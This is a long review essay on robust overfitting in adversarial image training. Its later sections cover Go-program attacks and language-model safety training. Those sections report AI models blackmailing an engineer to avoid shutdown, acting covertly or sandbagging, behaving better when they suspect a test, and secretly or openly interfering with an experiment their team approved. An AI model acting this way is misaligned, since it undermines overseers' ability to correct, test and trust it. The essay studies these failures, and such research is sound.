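A method can remove the late decline and still leave most of the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. It can also narrow the gap by making the network worse on training images without making it better on new ones. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image a cat has no decline and no gap, but its robust accuracy is 10% on both sets. The size of the decline is therefore a poor measure of a remedy unless it is reported with the final robust accuracy.

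### Softer labels for harder images

Label smoothing did little in Dong and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because it treats easy and hard images alike. Lee and colleagues developed a version that depends on difficulty. They count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs and rescale the counts to a score *s* between 0 and 1. For the rest of training, the target probability for the correct class is

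$$1 - (1-\lambda)\, s_i,$$

where λ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the remainder equally. If λ is 0.5, an image halfway between the easiest and the hardest has a target of 0.75, and the easiest keeps its one-hot label.

On CIFAR-10, softening the labels of hard images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet28-10 under Adaptive Auto Attack from 51.80% to 54.03%. Spreading the same total amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%, and removing the hardest tenth of the images gave 52.56%. The choice of which images to smooth evidently matters, which supports the view that hard images do more harm than easy ones. Softening their labels also worked better than discarding them, so hard images must contain something useful for robustness.

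On SVHN, testing with PGD, the weaker attack, overstated the method's benefit. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 24 points under PGD, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but by only about seven points under Adaptive Auto Attack, from 35.20% to 42.01%.

### Changing the weight of each image

Geometry-aware reweighting gives more weight to the training images that PGD defeats in the fewest steps, whereas the hard-image explanation implies that they should get less. Liu and colleagues note that the resulting networks later proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. They take this as support for their claim that fitting hard images doesn't produce real robustness.

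However, a method that gives easy images more weight failed in a similar way. When Yu and colleagues scaled up small losses, the decline stopped, but the network became much weaker against AutoAttack. With their CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.1 gets 15 times its normal weight. This works like a much larger learning rate for that image, and the coarse updates keep the network from fitting it closely.

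Yu and colleagues explain that scaling the loss makes a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its raw scores, and they cite earlier work on geometry-aware reweighting that found the same weakness. That method's failure may therefore come from the scaling itself, and it is weak evidence about whether hard images are harmful.

Their second version of minimum-loss training avoids this problem. Before each update, it moves the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on the small-loss images, then calculates the update from the shifted weights. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way peaked at 54.65% accuracy under AutoAttack and ended at 54.56%, while ordinary training fell from 52.13% to 46.09%. But when Yu and colleagues restricted close fitting further by raising the loss threshold above 1.5, robustness declined and training sometimes collapsed.

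Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight in a form of adversarial training that saves time by starting each attack from the previous epoch's altered image. They made each image's weight proportional to the probability that the network assigned to the correct class under attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%. Softening the labels with the network's own past predictions raised it to 51.17%.

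### Restraining the trainer

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to an imbalance between the trainer and the attacker after the learning-rate cut. Their remedy, ReBAT, restrains the trainer by cutting the learning rate less sharply and by penalizing differences between the network's predictions and those of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first's.

Averaging the weights is not enough by itself. In tests on CIFAR-10, the averaged network's accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 49.89% to 43.83%, because it gradually follows the network it averages. With both restraints, a PreActResNet-18 scored 51.13% at its best epoch and 51.22% at the end of training, and a WideResNet-34-10 scored 54.78% and 54.80%. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the larger network's final score to 55.72%.

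Another version also strengthens the attack after the cut. With this change, the smaller network ended at 51.39%, barely higher, while its clean accuracy dropped from 81.91% to 78.85%.

ReBAT also prevented the paired class errors that Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of false mappings. This fits their explanation, but any method that stops the network from fitting its training images closely might prevent these errors too.

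### Reusing old adversarial examples

In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) suggest that a network may become vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to withstand, because adversarial training discards its adversarial examples. They illustrate this with a small two-dimensional problem in which the decision boundary after one epoch misclassified some of the previous epoch's adversarial examples.

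Their method stores each image's altered version, $x''$, from the previous epoch and adds a term to the TRADES loss:

$$\beta'\, D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x'')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x'')\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The last factor gives more weight to old examples that the network still gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 improved from 48.84% to 49.79% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 from 21.98% to 24.24%. Storing examples from more than one earlier epoch did not help further.

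Extra training on stored failures therefore helped slightly here. But Mahdi and colleagues trained for only 70 epochs and evaluated each network at its most robust epoch, so their results don't show whether the method reduces or worsens the decline in robustness late in training.

### Extra and generated images

Adding a moderate amount of data improves robustness but doesn't stop it from declining later in training. Rice and colleagues still needed early stopping after adding 500,000 images. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they continued training an already robust network on additional CIFAR-10-style images. Five epochs of ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.01% to 55.49%, but training beyond that began to reduce its robustness. Giving hard images less weight and penalizing differences between predictions on clean and attacked images raised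 the five-epoch result to 56.99%.

The picture changes with tens of millions of images, which researchers produce with diffusion models, a type of image generator. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. They did not use early stopping. These are the test accuracies at the end of training, in percent, with robust accuracy measured by a 40-step PGD attack:

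| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Adding generated images to the training set raised robust accuracy by up to 17 points. Some of that gain may come from avoiding the late decline in robust accuracy that occurred without them. But clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, and robust overfitting usually leaves clean accuracy intact, so the network must have learned a great deal about the classes from the extra images. With enough generated images, the real ones were almost unnecessary.

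Longer training also becomes useful again. When Wu and colleagues extended the training of one transformer from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.31% to 72.52%. A larger transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They list the previous best result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, as 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, their best network reached only 44.07%.

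### How far can scale go?

Researchers can also use large datasets to separate memorization from other causes of error. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize particular images. If memorization were the only obstacle, these networks should have become almost perfectly robust as they grew.

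They did not. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that, for generated images as good as real ones, becomes

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. *L* is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* does not. With good images, the most efficient use of computing power is to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they used. For the same training cost, a network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million by about one point.

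Their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what their best network used, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 some 3,000 years. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can't be precise, and better training methods would change it, but it suggests that gaining the next 15 points by scaling up current methods would take a very large amount of computation.

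*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports similar diminishing returns for certified robustness, which counts an image only if a proof rules out every attack within the budget. For networks with a strictly limited Lipschitz constant, each doubling of the dataset helped less than the one before. Randomized smoothing, another certified method, kept improving with more data, so the limits depend partly on the method.

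### Comparing networks with people

To find out why robust accuracy would level off at 90% instead of 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. This is probably an overestimate, since the attacks targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower accuracy further. Three raters from the research team are also a very small sample.

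People judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original class. Some of these images had become ambiguous. For 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable object of another class.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist, but they measured distances between real images. An altered picture of a horse can look like a deer to people without being close, pixel by pixel, to any picture of a deer in the dataset. A classifier might get a perfect score on the benchmark, but it would have to contradict human judgement on such pictures.

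Invalid images are also some direct evidence that attacks can make a correct label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also produce invalid images, and a network that fits these images learns to give answers that people would reject. Attacks on less robust networks may less often change what people see, so invalid images could make up a smaller share of the data in the usual experiments on robust overfitting.

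However, invalid test images do not explain why networks score lower than people. On all the attacked images, the best network scored 73.71%, about 17 points below the human estimate of 90.46%. Without the invalid images, the scores were 79.49% and 96.46%, still about 17 points apart.

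## Does training on failures fix the instances or the disposition?

Adversarial training finds a network's mistakes and corrects them. This might stop the mistakes only on the training images, or it might remove the network's tendency to make them on any image. Networks trained on tens of millions of generated images still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10's attacked test images, so even the best training weakens the tendency without removing it.

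### Two kinds of fix

An instance fix is correct behaviour on the cases a system trained on. In adversarial training, each case is a training image together with everything the attacker can turn it into. Write ŷ(*x*) for the class that the network chooses for an image. A complete instance fix then means

$$\hat y(x') = y_i \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x_i), \; i = 1, \dots, n.$$

A disposition fix is correct behaviour across the whole range of cases from which the training cases came. Real systems achieve it only partly, so it is best expressed as a share:

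$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat y(a(x)) = y \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of images and labels, and 𝒜 is the set of attacks that matter. If 𝒜 contains every change within the perturbation budget, *R* is the network's robust accuracy on new images against the strongest possible attacker. If training fixes the disposition completely, *R* = 1.

Fixing the training instances guarantees almost nothing about *R*, because 50,000 training images are a negligible share of all the images that could occur. *R* also depends on the choice of 𝒟 and 𝒜. For example, a network with *R* = 0.5 at a budget of 8/255 may have an *R* near zero at a much larger budget.

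### Mimics

Philosophers similarly distinguish between what an object does and what it is disposed to do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

The philosopher David Lewis discussed a counterexample to the idea that anything that would break if struck is fragile. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear it and tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it only mimics fragility. Striking it again in the same room would never reveal this, but striking it out of that person's earshot would.

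A network that stores the right label for the region around each training image mimics robustness in much the same way. It resists attacks on those images but not on others. Lewis's answer to the puzzle was that an object counts as fragile only if it would break by a direct and standard process, without help from an eavesdropper. The equivalent for a classifier would be to count a correct answer as robust only if the network reached it through features that also work on new images. That is hard to check, because no complexity measure researchers have tried reliably identifies networks that have memorized their training data.

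The comparison isn't exact, because the person who tears up the dish is separate from it, while the stored labels are part of the network. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can make it mimic a disposition. Stating the conditions precisely avoids this dispute. The network is disposed to withstand attacks on 50,000 particular images, but not on pictures of the same ten classes in general.

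### The argument from training error

The case against relying on performance in training has four steps:

1. Adversarial training chooses a network's weights by their loss on attacked training images.
2. An instance fix makes this loss low, and so does a disposition fix.
3. A network can have an instance fix and nothing more. Networks trained with TRADES on random labels withstood attacks on over 99% of their training images, although there was no general pattern to learn.
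4. A low training loss therefore cannot show that a network has a disposition fix. Researchers have to test it on cases and attacks that they kept out of training.

High training accuracy under attack suggests that a network has used patterns shared between images if it was trained with augmentation and weight decay, but not if it was trained without regularizers. With both regularizers, Dong and colleagues' networks fitted true labels under attack far better than random labels.

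The argument also doesn't show that networks trained on true labels merely memorize, only that they could.

Testing a network on new images and testing it with new attacks measure different kinds of generalization. Networks trained against a one-step attack can fail against PGD, which they didn't see in training. Networks trained against PGD can withstand it on nearly every training image and still fail against it on most new images.

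A large test set gives a precise estimate of how well a network will handle new images under the same attack. If a network withstands an attack on half of 10,000 test images, its robust accuracy against that attack is 50%, give or take about one percentage point. More images would narrow this margin but would not show how the network would do against a stronger attack.

### How much of a disposition do networks learn?

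Adversarial training fixes part of the disposition as well as the instances. It raises robust accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from near zero to about 50%, which memorizing answers for the training images can't explain.

Adversarially trained networks learn to resist attacks far better on typical images than on atypical ones. An overall robust accuracy of 50% therefore roughly means a fairly reliable disposition to resist attacks on common kinds of image and almost none on rare kinds, not an even chance on every new image.

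The result also depends on when training stops. Early updates improve robustness on new images. Later updates use the same objective and attack, but they improve robustness only on the training images and undo some of what the network had learned. Adversarial training can therefore fix either the instances or the disposition, and stopping early preserves more of the general fix.

A deeper objection is that the two kinds of fix differ only in degree. In Feldman and Zhang's work on ordinary training, for example, memorizing one rare image often helped a network recognize one similar test image, which is more than an instance fix but far less than a disposition fix.

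Some philosophers think dispositions come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. On their view, one object is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of those cases. *R* is a proportion of this kind.

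The objection is right that fixing instances and fixing the disposition differ by degree, but the distinction still holds. The random-label networks, for example, clearly had only an instance fix. The question to ask about a training method is therefore how quickly correct behaviour falls off as cases become less like those in training.

Manley and Wasserman's account requires some way of weighting very different cases against one another, and critics doubt that a principled one exists. Researchers who use CIFAR-10 avoid the problem by convention, since everyone tests on the same 10,000 images. Nobody has an equivalent list of all the opponents a game-playing program might face, or of all the requests people might make of a language model.

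### Go programs

The board game Go provides a test, outside image classification, of how far corrections generalize. Go programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a specially trained opponent could beat them, even though it loses to human amateurs. The opponent wins by luring the program into misjudging a group of stones that forms a loop. Researchers call this a cyclic attack, and one of them learned to carry it out without a computer.

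Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether training could remove this weakness from KataGo, the strongest open-source program. They expected Go to be a favourable setting for defence because an attacker can make only legal moves, resisting attacks need not weaken a program's normal play, and a good defence exists, since people can teach a novice to avoid the trap.

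KataGo improves by playing against itself, and from December 2022 its developer started a small share of these games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the improved program, it won 92% of games. The extra training used 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

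Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved program. After each round, the program could beat the attackers it had already met if it searched enough positions before each move. It was still vulnerable to the next attacker and to others that they trained separately.

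The table shows how often new attackers won. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defending program | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
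| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

Training on attacks gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. But the program never learned the general lesson about loops that human players pick up easily. People see only subtle differences between the cyclic attacks and find none much harder to defend against than another.

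Changing the network's design did not fix the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect the weakness comes from learning by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore cyclic positions.

The fix was narrow in these experiments, but in a different way from an image classifier's. KataGo beat a known attacker across many separate games, so it had not just stored the right reply to particular positions, but its correct play was specific to the attacker's strategy. No one has measured how much KataGo memorizes, and memorization isn't needed to explain the result. Training on only a few forms of an attack may give a program too little variety to learn a general defense.

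Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of different attacks might also work, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

### Language models in unfamiliar situations

Developers of language models also train on failures, by collecting harmful requests and teaching the model to respond well to them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training fell short for Claude 4, a family of models from Anthropic. Nearly all of the training on harmful requests used chat conversations. The models sometimes behaved badly when Anthropic tested them as agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In one fictional scenario, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

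Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training. In situations that training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, a Claude model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

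Broader training narrowed the gap. The researchers kept the harmful requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Although the tools were of no use for answering the requests, adding these conversations to training produced a small but significant improvement in how the model behaved as an agent.

They also tried training directly on the failure. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bait. The results, averaged over three similar tests, were:

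| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training differs from the tests much more than in the other rows.

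The reduction from 22% to 15% is small, considering how closely the training scenarios resembled the tests. Even the larger reductions don't show that training fixed the disposition, because the tests cover only three kinds of misbehaviour. A broader automated audit gives better evidence. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve its results, while the model trained on giving advice did best.

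Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it illustrates how fixing only the instances can make a test useless as a warning while the underlying tendency remains.

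### Teaching reasons

If correcting individual cases doesn't generalize far enough, a developer might teach the principles behind the corrections instead. In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its models should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, similarly describes models that understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

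These documents set out what the companies want but are not evidence that the approach works. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new document. The company is looking for training methods that would help models internalize it.

Kutasov and colleagues' table provides some evidence that teaching a model reasons helps. The two sets of 30 million tokens showed the same correct actions, and the one with more ethical reasoning worked far better. A repeat with equal numbers of examples gave similar results. However, the researchers produced the better responses by giving the model extra instructions about honesty, deference and transparency, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasoning.

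In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment with an artificial example. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese. Before this, they had trained each copy on a different set of documents. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the first set preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

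The experiment illustrates the same point as the argument from training error, but with two dispositions instead of memorization. Because the cheese conversations were compatible with both dispositions, the explanations determined which one the model learned.

The researchers then applied the method to more serious behaviour. They wrote documents about why an AI should accept being replaced, then trained two models on the documents and afterwards on examples of good behaviour in ordinary conversation. In tests where the model worked as an email agent and discovered it might be replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the examples worked nearly as well alone.

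The documents addressed self-preservation, which the tests also measured, so the result shows that a model can apply principles in a new setting, but not that the principles improve its behaviour on unrelated matters. The advantage over ordinary training also shrank with more data. For one of the two models, enough examples with reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero without the documents.

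Explaining the reasons for rules may not be the only way to improve a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke them into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful act. For one model, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Detailed rules cover more cases directly, so they can improve behaviour without the model understanding the values behind them.

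OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training. The first copy gave better answers on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two were about equal on most chat tests, and on agentic tests neither differed significantly from a copy trained on no such documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

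These findings fit Li and colleagues' results better than they first appear to, since that study also found that documents alone did little. They are harder to reconcile with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw blackmail fall from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by general chat training. The blackmail test was also one of the few on which OpenAI's researchers saw a benefit from good examples. The content of the documents may matter, as may the training that follows them. But a method that works on one blackmail test and few others does not generalize widely.

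A model can also memorize the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled it better also behaved better in the blackmail test, which the researchers see as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. But more training on the documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

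*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a language model when the principles it reports match how it responds to requests. This consistency improved even for principles and kinds of request that the researchers had kept out of training. But a model can be consistent without behaving well, for example if it says it will help with harmful requests and then does.

### Models that recognize a test

Testing a system on cases kept out of training works only if the system treats them like any other case. An image classifier can be expected to do so, but a language model can sometimes tell from the details of a scenario that the scenario is fictional. In Anthropic's original report on blackmail by AI agents, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

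In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported on training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. They checked the effects on tasks that the models had not trained on. Good behaviour on those tasks could mean that a model had lost the tendency to act covertly or that it had become better at noticing tests, and these two explanations are difficult to separate.

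The electro-fink, an example from philosophy, fits this problem better than the styrofoam dish. It is an imaginary device attached to a dead electrical wire. It detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. If the device responded only to an inspector's probe, every inspection would find a live wire, but the wire would be dead the rest of the time. Testing more wires or more often would not help unless the probe looked like an ordinary conductor.

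In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. Several of those ten, including Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 of 20 runs, blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

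Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would provoke failures, partly by adjusting them to particular models, so their figures don't measure how often models misbehave in general. They do show that good results on one set of tests did not rule out failures on newly written ones.

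### Limits of the comparison

The argument from training error applies to any system that learns from examples, but the explanation for robust overfitting is much more specific. Several differences make it hard to extend that explanation to Go programs and language models.

For image classifiers, the perturbation budget defines exactly which altered images count as the same case. At 8/255, each colour value can take at most 17 values, and the correct label is supposed to stay the same for every combination. Language has no such boundary. Someone can reword a harmful request in countless ways, and a small change of context can make the same request harmless. Even the correct response is a matter of judgement, and Lynch and colleagues used another language model to classify what happened in each run.

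Memorization is especially likely in the usual image experiments because the datasets are small and networks train on the same images many times. KataGo, by contrast, keeps generating new games as it trains. Image classifiers trained on tens of millions of generated images also remained imperfect, so a system can fail on new cases without having memorized old ones.

The tests also differ in difficulty. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images, and researchers usually attack both with similar methods. Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to beat the defended program, and Kutasov and colleagues moved from cases where the model gives advice to cases where it acts as an agent. A failure in those settings may reflect the change in the kind of case rather than memorization, since an image classifier that had memorized nothing might also handle such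 a change badly.

Finally, a language model starts safety training with a lot of knowledge about people and ethics, while the image classifiers in most of these experiments start from random weights. Training on three million tokens of advice, a tiny amount compared with the text it had already been trained on, changed how a Claude model behaved as an agent. This training probably drew on something the model had already learned instead of building a new ability. An image network that fits a hard picture late in training may have no suitable robust features to use, so it has to rely on details of that picture.
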